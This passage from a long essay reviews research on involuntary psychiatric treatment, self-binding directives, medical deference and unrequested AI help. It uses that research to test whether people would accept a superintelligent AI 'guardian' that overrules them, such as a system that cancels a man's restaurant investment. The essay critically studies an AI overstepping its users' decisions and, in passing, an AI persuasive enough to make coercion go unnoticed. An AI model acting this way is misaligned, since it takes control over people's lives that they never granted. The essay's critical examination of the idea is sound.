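Tomas might therefore say, "I did need stopping, and I still resent how you did it." A survey limited to whether the system had been right would miss his resentment. Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who argued that later approval does not cancel the earlier refusal, but may show that doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight. It seems sensible to treat Tomas's later endorsement the same way, as long as the system didn't talk him into it.

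### How many approve, and for how long

The largest study of whether involuntary patients later endorse their admission recruited 2,326 patients at hospitals in 11 European countries. Researchers asked them, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and the researchers counted any answer above 5 as approval. One month after admission, 55 percent of respondents approved. After three months, when most of them had left the hospital, 63 percent did. About 11 percent of patients had picked the neutral 5, so not all of the remaining 37 percent thought their admission was wrong.

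Approval varied widely between countries. At one month it ranged from 39 percent in Lithuania to 71 percent in Italy, and at three months from 46 percent in Sweden to 86 percent in Italy. Some of these figures are based on only about 50 patients, and the researchers visited no more than five hospitals in any country. But large differences remained after they adjusted for patients' sex, diagnosis, symptoms and living situation. Perhaps some hospitals treated people better, or some countries detained only those who clearly needed it. Patients may also have differed in how much authority they expected doctors to have. Whatever the reason, no single percentage can describe how many people come to accept being overruled.

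Approval may also fade. In a related study of involuntary patients at 22 English hospitals, only 40 percent of those interviewed a year later thought their admission had been justified. The researchers interviewed 396 of the 1,570 eligible patients at that point, about a quarter. The patients they missed may well have been angrier than those they interviewed, in which case the true figure would be lower.

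In the English study, patients who had been functioning better when they were admitted were less likely to approve of the admission a year later. That is a bad sign for an AI guardian, because most of the adults it overruled would be functioning well. Tomas, who remembers making an ordinary decision to invest in a restaurant, has less reason to see why someone stepped in than a man who remembers hearing voices.

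Patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were also more likely to express approval a year later. Each additional point of satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, multiplied the odds of approval by 1.27, so a patient who was five points more satisfied would have about 3.3 times the odds. Decent treatment may lead patients to approve, or some patients may be consistently easier to please.

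The type of coercion also seems to matter. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* analyzed data from ten European countries. Among patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7 percent later approved of their admission, compared with 64.6 percent of the others. The gap is modest considering how unpleasant forced medication is. Seclusion and physical restraint made no clear difference to approval.

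### Whether the treatment helped

The "thank you" theory assumes that involuntary treatment helps the patient. *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) found only limited improvements in patients' health and social lives in the year after admission. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how the same people would have fared without being admitted.

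In *A Danger to Self and Others* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied emergency psychiatric evaluations in the county that includes Pittsburgh. The next available doctor took each case, so patients were assigned to doctors practically at random. Some doctors hospitalized about 64 percent of the people they saw and others about 93 percent. For many patients, involuntary treatment therefore depended on chance, almost as in a randomized trial.

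The method measures the effect of hospitalization on borderline cases, the roughly 43 percent of patients about whom doctors might disagree. Hospitalizing them raised their risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from 1.1 percent. It also raised their risk of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from 3.3 percent. Hospitalized patients earned less afterwards, and more of them used homeless shelters, so the disruption to their lives may have outweighed the benefits of care. The result comes from one county and doesn't apply to people every doctor would have admitted.

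The doctors presumably meant well and knew far more about mental illness than most of their patients, but they still seem to have harmed many of the patients they overruled in borderline cases. A superior agent might avoid this by predicting who would benefit, but the people under its care could not tell from their own feelings whether it had. Many European patients approved of their admissions, but if borderline cases there turn out as they do in Pittsburgh, admission probably harmed some of the patients who approved of it.

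### Being heard

Some involuntary psychiatric patients don't feel coerced. Lessard-Deschênes, Pariseau-Legault and colleagues reviewed 143 publications in *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care* (2025) and report that up to 74 to 80 percent of involuntary patients feel coerced, as do 22 to 25 percent of voluntary ones. Some voluntary patients evidently sign the admission form because they expect the doctor to commit them if they don't.

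In the 1990s, American researchers working with Gardner developed the MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale to measure how coerced patients feel. It asks patients how much influence, control, choice and freedom they had in their admission to hospital. The researchers also asked about *procedural justice*, meaning whether patients had a chance to say what they wanted, whether people took it seriously, and whether the process was fair.

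For *Perceived coercion in mental hospital admission*, Lidz, Hoge and colleagues (1995) interviewed 157 patients at two hospitals, 42 percent of whom were involuntary. Legal status and threats were related to feeling coerced, but only procedural justice was related to it at both hospitals and among both voluntary and involuntary patients. Of two people under the same legal order, the one who thought she had received a fair hearing would typically feel less coerced. Cascardi and Poythress, in *Correlates of Perceived Coercion during Psychiatric Hospital Admission*, found the same link among patients who had all initially been detained. Later researchers have also found it in forensic hospitals, which treat people from the criminal justice system.

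These studies rely on patients' accounts of fairness and coercion. A man furious about being in the hospital may say that nobody listened to him even if a nurse listened for an hour. To address this, the MacArthur researchers compared the accounts of patients, clinicians and relatives with medical records in 171 cases and worked out what had most probably happened. Threats, orders and legal force were associated with feeling coerced, but persuasion was not. This confirms that patients respond to real events, although the comparison did not independently measure how fairly staff had treated them.

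Feeling coerced may do lasting damage. In *Perceived coercion during admission into psychiatric hospitalization increases risk of suicide attempts*, Jordan and McNiel followed 905 patients for a year and found more suicide attempts among those who had felt coerced at admission. They adjusted for other differences between the groups, but people in deeper despair may be more likely both to attempt suicide and to feel that everyone is against them.

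An AI guardian could keep felt coercion low, because it would have time to listen to every objection and would never need to threaten anyone it could persuade. But a system as persuasive as Hinton expects could talk nearly everyone into nearly anything, and hardly anyone would feel coerced. Felt coercion would then be a poor measure of how much freedom people had left.

Getting a hearing from a superior agent is also odd because the agent may have nothing to learn from it. A judge may learn something when Ruth explains why she wants to stay in her house, but Tomas's system may have predicted his whole argument before he spoke. Even if it listens patiently, he will probably suspect that it had already decided. Patients in the MacArthur studies felt less coerced when they thought people had seriously considered what they said, and patience alone may not convince Tomas of that.

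### When the ward cannot follow the reasons

A human psychiatrist can usually tell patients why they are in the hospital, even if the patients disagree. A guardian much more intelligent than its ward may have reasons that the ward could not understand from any honest summary. A study from Berlin suggests how people might react to such a guardian.

Wullschleger, Vandamme and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between perceived coercion and perceived justification of coercive measures*, analyzed questionnaires from 97 psychiatric patients, most of whom had been tied down or locked in a room. The patients rated possible reasons for the coercive measures, including their own condition, such as being restless or a danger to others, and faults in the staff, such as incompetence, arbitrariness or a wish to punish. The more patients blamed the staff, the more coercive and distressing they found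 the experience. How far they attributed it to their own condition made no detectable difference.

So it may do little good to convince Tomas that he was being reckless. It may matter more that he doesn't think the system is careless or capricious, and people often reach that conclusion when they get no reason they can understand. (The questionnaires overlapped somewhat, which may have exaggerated the link, and patients who found the experience unbearable may have blamed the staff for that reason.)

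Besides checking the system's record, Tomas could look for signs that it is arbitrary, for example by checking whether it applies the same rules to Irena's investments as to his. An independent auditor could test it on thousands of old cases whose outcomes are known. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, which combined interview studies, suggests that good results would count in the system's favor, because patients felt more coerced when the treatment seemed useless or the ward unsafe.

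Checking a guardian system's decisions works best where their results are visible. If the system stops a patient from having an operation and she lives another six years, no one will know how long she would have lived with it. An auditor could compare large groups of patients, but this patient would have to take the decision about her own body on trust.

### Permission given in advance

Everyone discussed so far had someone else's judgment imposed on them. Some people with mental illness instead write a *self-binding directive*, which asks clinicians in advance to overrule their later objections in stated circumstances. This is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

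*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of people with bipolar disorder. The disorder causes episodes of depression and of mania, a state of extreme energy in which people may spend their savings or stop sleeping. Between episodes, most people can think clearly about what they would want next time. Of the 932 respondents, 77 percent thought self-binding was a good idea. The researchers then analyzed the reasons given by 565 of them, of whom 463 (82 percent) were in favor, 65 (12 percent) were against and 37 were undecided.

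Among those in favor, 89 percent said their main reason was that illness distorts their thinking. Several described themselves as a different person when ill. One, who already had such an arrangement with mental health staff, saw being overruled as a way of staying in charge and wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Opponents of the directives gave different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Forty percent thought their judgment when ill was still valid, or at least still theirs. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, but expected psychiatrists to treat it as a disaster. About half raised practical problems, such as the risk that they would change their minds while well and forget to update the document. A few trusted a clinician who could see them in a crisis more than their own guess from a year earlier, and wanted doctors to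 have more discretion.

The high level of support should be treated with some caution. The charity Bipolar UK invited about 20,000 people on its mailing list, and only 5.6 percent completed the survey. Respondents first read that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. They were then asked whether an advance plan should stand even if the person no longer agreed with it, with no mention of locked wards or injections. The survey was about the idea of self-binding, so it does not show how people feel when a doctor holds them to their directive.

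Still, many supporters had experienced coercion themselves. Thirty-six percent had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25 percent of opponents. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the same survey, also found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. People who have seen what they do in a crisis may have more reason to want someone to stop them. But an AI guardian would have to earn people's trust before they could sensibly sign such a document.

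These results are among the most encouraging for guardianship because they suggest that people can endorse being overruled, even by force. But a directive differs from the guardianship Hinton proposes because the person writes it and it applies only in circumstances they have described. Those circumstances are usually temporary, so the person recovers, sees what happened and can revoke the directive. Tomas could set up something similar by telling his system to block any large investment he orders after midnight or within a week of a funeral. If he could cancel the rule with a month's notice, he would still be in charge of his own life, though some decisions would take longer.

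It would be different if Tomas signed over all his money permanently. He is not ill when he disagrees with his system about a restaurant, and no later recovery will show which of them was right. As the years pass, he will also have less in common with the man who signed. A convert or a new father may have excellent reasons to want something his younger self ruled out.

Someone must also decide when a directive applies. Twelve people, six who supported self-binding and six who did not, worried that doctors might use a directive while the patient was still capable of deciding. If Tomas's system judges whether he is thinking clearly, and treats his disagreement as a sign that he isn't, it could stop him at any time, even though he only gave it permission to do so in a crisis. He could reduce this risk by having someone else, such as Irena, make that judgment.

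## Adults who willingly let someone else decide

People who sign a self-binding directive expect to be ill when it takes effect. But many adults let someone else decide for them even when they are thinking clearly. They ask a surgeon to choose the operation, let a boss direct their career, or leave a problem to God. So adults don't always resist when someone they consider wiser takes charge. They vary widely in how much they hand over and how they fare afterwards.

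### What patients want from their doctors

Suppose Irena has a tumor that can be treated in two ways. On the Control Preferences Scale, a widely used questionnaire, she would pick one of five roles in choosing the treatment. *Role Mismatch in Medical Decision-Making Participation Is Associated with Anxiety and Depression* lists them: she could decide by herself, decide after seriously considering her doctor's opinion, share the decision, let the doctor decide after seriously considering her opinion, or leave everything to the doctor. Researchers call the first two roles active and the last two passive.

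*Patients' preferred and perceived level of involvement in decision making* (2021) reviewed 31 studies of cancer patients. A median of 25 percent of patients wanted an active role, 46 percent wanted a shared role, and 27 percent wanted a passive one. So about a quarter of cancer patients want the doctor to make the final decision, although some of them want the doctor to listen to their views first.

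The share of patients who prefer a passive role differs widely between groups. It was 40.5 percent in *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan*, but only 8 percent among the 71 kidney transplant patients in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, perhaps because they had lived with their disease for years and knew a lot about it. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* cites a study of 3,312 Germans over 64, in which women and people who were younger, healthier or better educated were more likely to want an active role. If the same is true of younger adults, a healthy 45-year-old like Tomas would be less willing than most to let someone else decide.

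Patients have also become keener to take part in medical decisions. Chewning, Bylund and colleagues (2012), in *Patient preferences for shared decisions*, reviewed 115 studies. The proportion of studies in which most patients preferred to share decisions rose from 50 percent of those published before 2000 to 71 percent of later ones. Doctors were increasingly inviting patients to take part during those years, so patients may have come to want the role they were offered, and their preferences could shift back under a guardian.

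The wording of the question matters too. Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer (2020), in *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction*, asked 13,902 hospital patients in Chicago whether they would rather leave medical decisions to their doctor. Seventy-one percent said they would, far more than the 27 percent in the cancer review, probably in part because the question doesn't mention sharing the decision. A patient who wants a long talk with the doctor before he decides could still say yes.

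In *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, 87 percent of 406 Ethiopians with chronic diseases said they follow their provider's advice even when they disagree. They may comply because they respect their doctors' judgment or because they have no other doctor to go to.

Many patients don't get the role they want; in the median study in the 2021 review, 70 percent did. More patients ended up with a passive role (34 percent) than wanted one (27 percent). *Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making* reports on an American study of 5,315 patients, who rated their care lower when the doctor had controlled the decision. A guardian that treated everyone alike would therefore disappoint many people, whichever approach it chose. To avoid this, it would have to find out who wants to be looked after, and in which decisions.

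### Wanting a recommendation

Some doctors leave decisions to patients more than most patients would like. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments on this with 3,867 people. In the first, participants imagined facing a difficult choice between two medical procedures and asking their doctor what to do. The doctor either recommended one procedure or told them the choice was theirs.

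On a 7-point scale, participants rated a doctor who made a recommendation as more helpful (4.58 compared with 4.04) and more competent (5.08 compared with 4.68) than one who did not. They rated the two as equally ethical. Participants also found advisers who made recommendations more helpful for decisions about a retirement plan or a presentation at work. When participants saw both kinds of doctor side by side, 67.5 percent chose the one who gave a recommendation. But when the researchers asked 127 real doctors which approach patients would prefer, the doctors split about evenly.

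The recommendations that Kassirer and colleagues call "paternalistic" don't limit anyone's choice. The participants wanted help with a decision that remained theirs, and they preferred a recommendation only when they found the decision difficult. Tomas might be grateful if his system told him which of two confusing pension plans to take. But he had already made up his mind about the restaurant, so he did not find that decision difficult.

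### Parents of dying infants

Some decisions are so painful that people might prefer not to make them. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, examined interviews with 19 parents or couples whose newborn babies had died after life support was withdrawn or limited. The nine American families had made this decision themselves, while doctors had made it in the ten French cases.

The American parents often blamed themselves. One said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and most expressed less grief than the Americans. A French mother named Nora said she had never blamed herself and did not regret the decision, because she had not made it.

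However, neither group had a simple preference. Most of the Americans seemed satisfied to have taken part in decisions about treatment, but wished they had not had to make this one. Denise, in France, said she preferred the doctors to decide, then added that they shouldn't be the only ones with a say. Parents in both countries wanted to be adequately informed. For the French, this was partly a way to be sure the doctors had decided properly.

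The two groups differed in other ways that could explain why the French parents coped better. American hospitals changed medical teams more often, and French parents had more faith in medical authority. Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which students, most of them undergraduates at Cornell University, imagined being the parent of Julie, a premature baby with a brain hemorrhage. Continuing her treatment risked death or a crippling disability, and withdrawing it meant certain death.

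In the first experiment, some students decided whether to withdraw treatment. Others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw it, either after explaining both options or without mentioning that treatment could continue. The table compares these last two groups with the students who chose withdrawal themselves. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Average rating | Student decided | Doctors decided and explained both options | Doctors decided without mentioning the alternative |
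|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.35 | 6.61 | 7.53 |
| Liked their own role | 1.60 | 6.54 | 5.77 |
| Would rather have had the other role | 2.74 | 4.76 | 4.48 |

The students who made the decision hated doing so, but had little wish to hand it to the doctors. Those who were spared the decision liked that, but were more interested in swapping roles than the deciders were. People seem to be able to dislike having a choice and still not want to lose it. Asking only whether they enjoy making decisions would miss this.

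Students felt better having the doctors decide only if the doctors explained both options. This is a problem for a guardian that wants to overrule people discreetly. People seemed to approve of discretion in the experiments on restrictive policies, but a life-or-death decision may be too important for them to overlook what the doctors left out.

In the second experiment, the doctors explained both options and continued the treatment. Students again felt less bad when the doctors decided (6.25 compared with 6.97), and the difference did not detectably depend on whether they agreed with the doctors. This is promising for guardianship because it suggests that people can feel relieved when someone else decides, even if they disagree with the choice. But only 20 students disagreed with the doctors' decision, and all of them were imagining the situation for a 15-minute study.

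The third experiment tested whether students who decided felt worse because they felt responsible. When the doctors said they thought withdrawal was the only option left, students who decided felt no worse than those who didn't (6.81 compared with 6.89). Botti and colleagues conclude that the statement made the choosers feel less responsible. However, without the statement the averages were 7.42 for choosers and 6.40 for the others, so nearly half of the change in the gap came from the others feeling worse. Still, a firm recommendation may give people much of the relief of not deciding while leaving them the decision.

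Few of a guardian's decisions would be between two terrible outcomes. Parents may be grateful not to make such a choice for their child, but Tomas was looking forward to owning part of a restaurant.

### Kind bosses and strict bosses

Research on paternalistic leadership examines bosses who act somewhat like parents. In 2000 Jiing-Lih Farh and Bor-Shiuan Cheng, who had studied this style in Chinese organizations, divided it into three parts. A *benevolent* leader looks after employees' personal welfare, for example by helping when a child is ill. An *authoritarian* leader demands obedience and keeps control of decisions. A *moral* leader sets a good example and doesn't abuse the position.

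Akanksha Bedi's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Paternalistic Leadership* (2020) found that employees with benevolent or moral leaders tend to have better attitudes and perform better, while those with authoritarian leaders tend to do worse. This is discouraging for Hinton's AI mother, because a boss can be benevolent without overruling anybody. The power to overrule people, which distinguishes a guardian from a kind friend, falls under the authoritarian part of paternalistic leadership.

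But the questionnaires that measure authoritarian leadership mix control with harshness. They include items on whether the boss makes all the decisions and whether the boss scolds people who miss their targets. Employees may mind the scolding much more than the control. An AI guardian could make every decision without scolding anyone, which few human bosses do. A 2013 study of a Chinese manufacturer, by Simon Chan and colleagues, found that authoritarian leadership was less strongly linked to low self-esteem and poor performance when the boss was also benevolent. Kindness may therefore soften the effects of control, though perhaps not enough to make employees welcome it.

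Culture seems to matter, but most of the evidence comes from East Asia, which makes broad comparisons difficult. Ekin Pellegrini, Terri Scandura and Vaidyanathan Jayaraman compared employees in India and the United States in 2010. Those with paternalistic bosses were more committed to their organization in both countries, but more satisfied with their jobs only in India. Individuals within a culture differ too. In a 2004 study in Taiwan, Cheng and colleagues found that employees with traditional views about authority responded better to authoritarian leaders than others did.

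All of these results are correlations, and contented employees may describe their bosses more kindly. Bosses serve the company as well as the employee, their authority mostly ends when the working day does, and employees can resign. A guardian with authority over someone's health and savings would control much more of that person's life.

### Leaving it to God

Believers who defer to God come closest to living under a superior agent they trust completely. They usually think that God knows everything and wants what is best for them. This removes two problems with the evidence on human guardians, who make mistakes and have interests of their own. If a believer with this view does badly while deferring to God, it is not because she thinks God is incompetent or self-interested.

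In 1988 the psychologist Kenneth Pargament and colleagues described three ways believers solve problems. Suppose a woman loses her job. If she is *self-directing*, she looks for another by herself, perhaps believing that God gave her the ability. If she is *deferring*, she waits for God to resolve the situation. If she is *collaborative*, she treats God as a partner, praying about which jobs to apply for and then writing the applications.

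Pargament and colleagues gave questionnaires to members of a Presbyterian and a Lutheran church. Those who deferred more to God tended to score lower on measures of competence, such as self-esteem and a sense of personal control, while those who collaborated with God or directed themselves tended to score higher. Feeling less capable was therefore associated with leaving everything to God, but not with all forms of relying on God.

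This fits self-determination theory's account of relying on others, and the finding that care home residents did worse at a jigsaw puzzle after someone had helped them with it. But it is only a correlation, and people who already feel incapable may be more inclined to leave things to God. Deferring may also be sensible when there is nothing useful to do, as Pargament later suggested. For example, a woman waiting for biopsy results gains little by directing herself.

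The self-directing style has drawbacks too. In a 1998 study of Presbyterians, Bickel, Pargament and others found that under heavy stress, more self-directing people tended to be more depressed, while more collaborative people tended to be less depressed. Collaboration therefore had the best results overall, which suggests an AI system would do better to work on problems with people than to solve problems for them.

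God is also an unusually hands-off guardian. A believer may be sure that God has a plan for her, but she has to work out what it is, and God does not usually stop her from acting against it. If she prays about a job and then feels at peace about taking it, she has arguably made the decision herself. Amy Wong-McDonald and Richard Gorsuch (2000) described a fourth style, *surrender*, which comes closer to accepting an override. Someone who surrenders gives up her own solution because she believes God wants something else. Even then, nobody forces her to, and she can change her mind about what God wants.

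### Does losing control make people want a protector?

According to compensatory control theory, people who feel powerless put more faith in God or the government. If that is right, a guardian could increase its own support by taking control away from people. In one of the experiments in *God and the Government* (2008), Kay and colleagues asked participants to write about a recent good event that they either had or had not controlled. Those who recalled lacking control then believed more strongly in a God who controls events. Using good events made it less likely that participants turned to God just because they were upset.

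Kay and colleagues also found, in survey data from 67 countries, that people who felt they had less control over their lives were more likely to want the government to take responsibility for people's welfare. A simpler explanation is that poor people often have less control over their lives and more need of government help.

The experiment on God did not replicate. In 2018 Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay himself, repeated it with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands, after preregistering their methods. Recalling a lack of control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country, and the statistical analysis favored no effect. People who generally felt less in control believed more strongly in such a God in the United States, but not in the Netherlands.

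The replication is much stronger evidence than the original because it was large and its analysis was fixed before anyone saw the data. Participants only wrote about a past event for a few minutes, so it leaves open whether years of having little control might change what people believe. But the evidence doesn't justify assuming that people will become attached to a guardian because it has made them powerless.

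### AI as doctor, teacher or companion

Researchers have also asked people whether they would give AI some of these roles. In a survey from the summer of 2023, 35,018 internet users in 35 countries said how much they agreed with four statements, including "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor." The other three were about an AI teacher for their child, a chatbot for a minor mental health problem and an AI companion to help with daily tasks.

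Magnus Liebherr and colleagues analyzed how the answers related to people's psychological needs. Feeling competent predicted willingness most consistently, especially for the doctor and the teacher, according to Dolan's *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (2026). People who felt more autonomous were more willing to have an AI companion or mental health adviser. Feeling close to other people made little difference overall.

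This is nearly the opposite of what compensatory control theory would predict, and it differs from Pargament's finding that people who defer to God tend to feel less competent. Perhaps capable people see an AI doctor as a tool they can handle, and expect to notice if it goes wrong. If so, they were not agreeing to a guardian. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, which could make them look both more competent and more willing.

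Willingness varied widely by region and was lowest in the Nordic and Germanic countries. In the Nordic countries, 32.9 percent would use an AI companion, compared with 62.5 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. For an AI teacher, the figures were 17.5 percent in the Nordic countries and 38.1 percent in the Arab-Islamic ones.

Nordic people do not seem to object to deferring as such. *Who wants to be involved in health care decisions?* found that 70 percent of Swedes wanted a health professional to decide their treatment, slightly more than the 66 percent in England. They may trust their doctors and see no reason to replace them with an AI. In countries with too few doctors and teachers, people may have no realistic alternative to an AI.

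The results have several weaknesses. Dolan notes that the survey measured each psychological need with a single sentence, and that Liebherr and colleagues could not establish that the questions meant the same thing in every culture. The questions were also hypothetical. Someone who says in a survey that they would let an AI diagnose them might ask for a human doctor after finding a lump. AI systems have also become far more capable since 2023, and many more people have used them, so the same people might answer differently now.

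*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey but reports much higher figures. On average across countries, 76 percent were willing to have an AI companion and 45 percent an AI doctor. The two papers must have counted the answers differently, so the differences between groups and roles are more informative than the percentages themselves. *Who lets AI take over?* found that women were less willing than men to accept AI in every role, with estimates of 35 percent for women and 49 percent for men for the AI doctor.

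None of the four statements gave the AI power to overrule anyone. A person can let an AI diagnose her and then refuse the treatment, so being willing to be diagnosed is very different from being willing to have a guardian.

### Expertise, trust, scope and a way out

People seem most willing to defer when they trust the other person, when that person knows more than they do, when the deference covers only a limited area, and when they can change their minds. The studies support some of these conditions better than others.

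People ask doctors for recommendations because doctors know more, but expertise alone isn't enough to make people defer. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that, of four roles, people were least willing to let AI be a doctor, the role that requires the most expertise, and most willing to let it be a companion. Doctors' mistakes can be fatal, and respondents in 2023 had good reason to doubt that an AI would make fewer. Their answers might change if an AI system had a long public record of outperforming doctors.

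The evidence on trust is more consistent. In Ruhnke and colleagues' study, 7.9 percent of the patients most opposed to leaving decisions to their doctor lacked confidence and trust in the doctors who treated them, compared with 3.9 percent of those most in favor. Patients stated their preference soon after admission to the hospital and rated their doctors a month after discharge, so their treatment during that stay probably did not shape the preference. But bad experiences with earlier doctors could explain both the preference and the distrust.

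Yankouskaya and colleagues found that trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness to accept an AI doctor. People with fairly high trust had an estimated 54.5 percent chance of accepting one, compared with 30.4 percent for people with fairly low trust. The paper gives contradictory descriptions of which end of the trust scale means high trust, so this result needs checking. Trust can also be misplaced, since a guardian that only seemed trustworthy would benefit from it as much as a benevolent one.

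Evidence from medicine suggests that people give up a whole area of life more readily than a single decision. *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making* compared groups of patients who answered general questions about medical decisions with groups who answered about a specific treatment, such as breast cancer surgery. Patients tended to want a passive role in 12 of the 29 groups asked general questions, but in only 2 of the 22 groups asked about a specific treatment.

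These were different patients with different illnesses, so the comparison is rough. But when people are thinking of dosages and blood tests, they may find it easy to say that the doctor should decide. A woman asked whether to have a breast removed may realize that the answer depends on how she feels about her body, which her surgeon doesn't know. People might likewise vote for a guardian in principle and then object to its first important decision about them.

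Limits on a guardian's scope may still matter, because each of these studies covered only one area, such as medicine, work or a single crisis. None tested whether people would hand over their health, money and career together, and participants in the economic experiments demanded a premium to give up even one decision.

People can leave their own treatment to experts without wanting experts in charge of everything. In *Who wants to be involved in health care decisions?*, 55 percent of Swedes wanted a say in how local health and social care is organized, compared with 33 percent of the English, although Swedes were at least as willing to let a professional choose their treatment. Similarly, people who happily let an AI manage their medication might still agree with Altman and Brockman that humanity should stay in control.

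The ability to withdraw is the hardest condition to test, because nearly everyone in these studies had it. The main exception is the French parents, who could not reverse the doctors' decision but still seemed to cope better than the Americans. This suggests that people may not need to be able to withdraw to feel relieved of one unbearable choice, but it is weak evidence about how they would respond to a guardian who makes thousands of ordinary choices for them.

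*Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* proposes letting competent patients voluntarily appoint a doctor to make medical decisions for them. The many patients who want to decide for themselves could continue to do so. A trial could let some patients revoke the appointment at any time and ask others to commit for six months. If both groups were equally content, and equally willing to resume making their own decisions at the end, that would be the first good evidence that people can be content to defer even when they cannot withdraw. However, all the patients would have volunteered, so the result might not apply to Hinton's AI mother, which would not depend on people volunteering.

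## Experiments with AI that helps unasked or gives unwelcome advice

A patient who leaves a decision to her doctor has usually gone to the doctor for help, but Hinton's AI mother would not wait for people to ask. Researchers have recently begun to test how people react when an AI system offers help they haven't requested, tells them what to do, or tells them they behaved badly. In all these experiments people could refuse the help or ignore the advice, so the results apply more directly to a guardian that interferes than to one that overrules people.

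### Help nobody requested

Psychologists call help *reactive* if the recipient asked for it and *anticipatory* if it comes before any request. A guardian that predicts what people need would mostly give anticipatory help. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether such help causes *self-threat*, the sense that something has damaged one's view of oneself as competent. They compared a human helper with a machine, since older research had found that help from other people can cause self-threat.

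In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Some participants read that they had asked the helper for ideas, and others read that the helper had offered some in an unprompted message. All participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence" and their willingness to accept the help.

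| Average rating | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Taylor, not asked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, not asked | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Participants found unrequested help more threatening than requested help from either helper, but the difference was larger for Taylor (1.00 points) than for ChatGPT (0.33). ChatGPT was more threatening than Taylor when participants had requested the help, but the two were about equally threatening when participants had not.

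Harari and Amir suggest that this is because people expect to return favors. A worker who gets ideas from Taylor can return the favor later, but he can't do much for ChatGPT. They did not measure whether participants thought this way. If they are right, a guardian would have a problem that politeness can't solve, because its wards could never repay its help.

Self-threat seems to explain only part of people's reluctance to accept unrequested help. In Harari and Amir's statistical model, each extra point of self-threat went with a fall of 0.42 points in willingness. Unrequested help from ChatGPT raised self-threat by 0.33 points, which would reduce willingness by about

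0.33 × 0.42 ≈ 0.14 points.

The actual drop was 0.52 points, so hurt pride accounts for roughly a quarter of it. Perhaps the rest arose because participants disliked the interruption or doubted that the ideas would be good. People would have fewer such doubts about a guardian with an excellent record.

The reactions were also fairly mild. If the scales were the usual 7-point ones, participants who imagined unrequested help from ChatGPT scored below the midpoint on average for self-threat and above it for willingness to accept the help.

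In the second experiment, 571 workers imagined using an AI add-on for PowerPoint. Self-threat averaged 2.47 among those who had asked for its help, 2.93 when the add-on offered help and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when it produced a draft presentation without asking. Offering first did not significantly reduce self-threat compared with acting automatically, and the margin of error suggests that any reduction is no more than about 0.2 points.

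This makes sense if people feel insulted by the suggestion that they need help, since an offer implies that as much as a finished draft does. But neither version took away a choice, because a worker can delete a draft he doesn't want. If Tomas's system had asked before canceling his order, it might have hurt his pride just as much, but he could have said no and made the investment.

### When the helper is more competent

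Harari and Amir did not tell participants that the AI was better than they were at making presentations. Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023), in *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*, varied the AI agent's competence relative to the user's in an experiment with 199 software developers. Unrequested help caused self-threat only when the agent was more competent than the developer.

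The old experiments on human helpers led to conflicting predictions about a superior guardian, and the developers' reactions support the more pessimistic one. However, developers may feel inadequate when they compare themselves with a better programmer, but not when the gap is so large that comparison seems pointless. The experiment doesn't show whether self-threat would keep growing as the agent became more capable or eventually fade.

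*Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 135 people in which unrequested help increased self-threat more when the task was important to a person's identity. A guardian could probably do most people's tax returns without offending them, though it might offend an accountant. But people also define themselves by many of the decisions a guardian would have most reason to overrule, such as whether to marry someone or give up a career.

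*When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) reports some evidence against the idea that people will mind unrequested help less as they become familiar with AI. The 92 participants imagined working on code that was taking longer than usual. In one version, they asked an AI agent to take over. In the other, the agent remarked that they were slow and offered to take over. In both, they could not review the agent's code before their team received it.

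Participants who got the unrequested offer reported a greater loss of confidence in their own competence (4.21 versus 3.45 on a 7-point scale) and expected to be less satisfied with the system (3.14 versus 4.23). The effect on confidence increased by an estimated 0.70 points with each extra point of self-rated knowledge about AI, on a 7-point scale.

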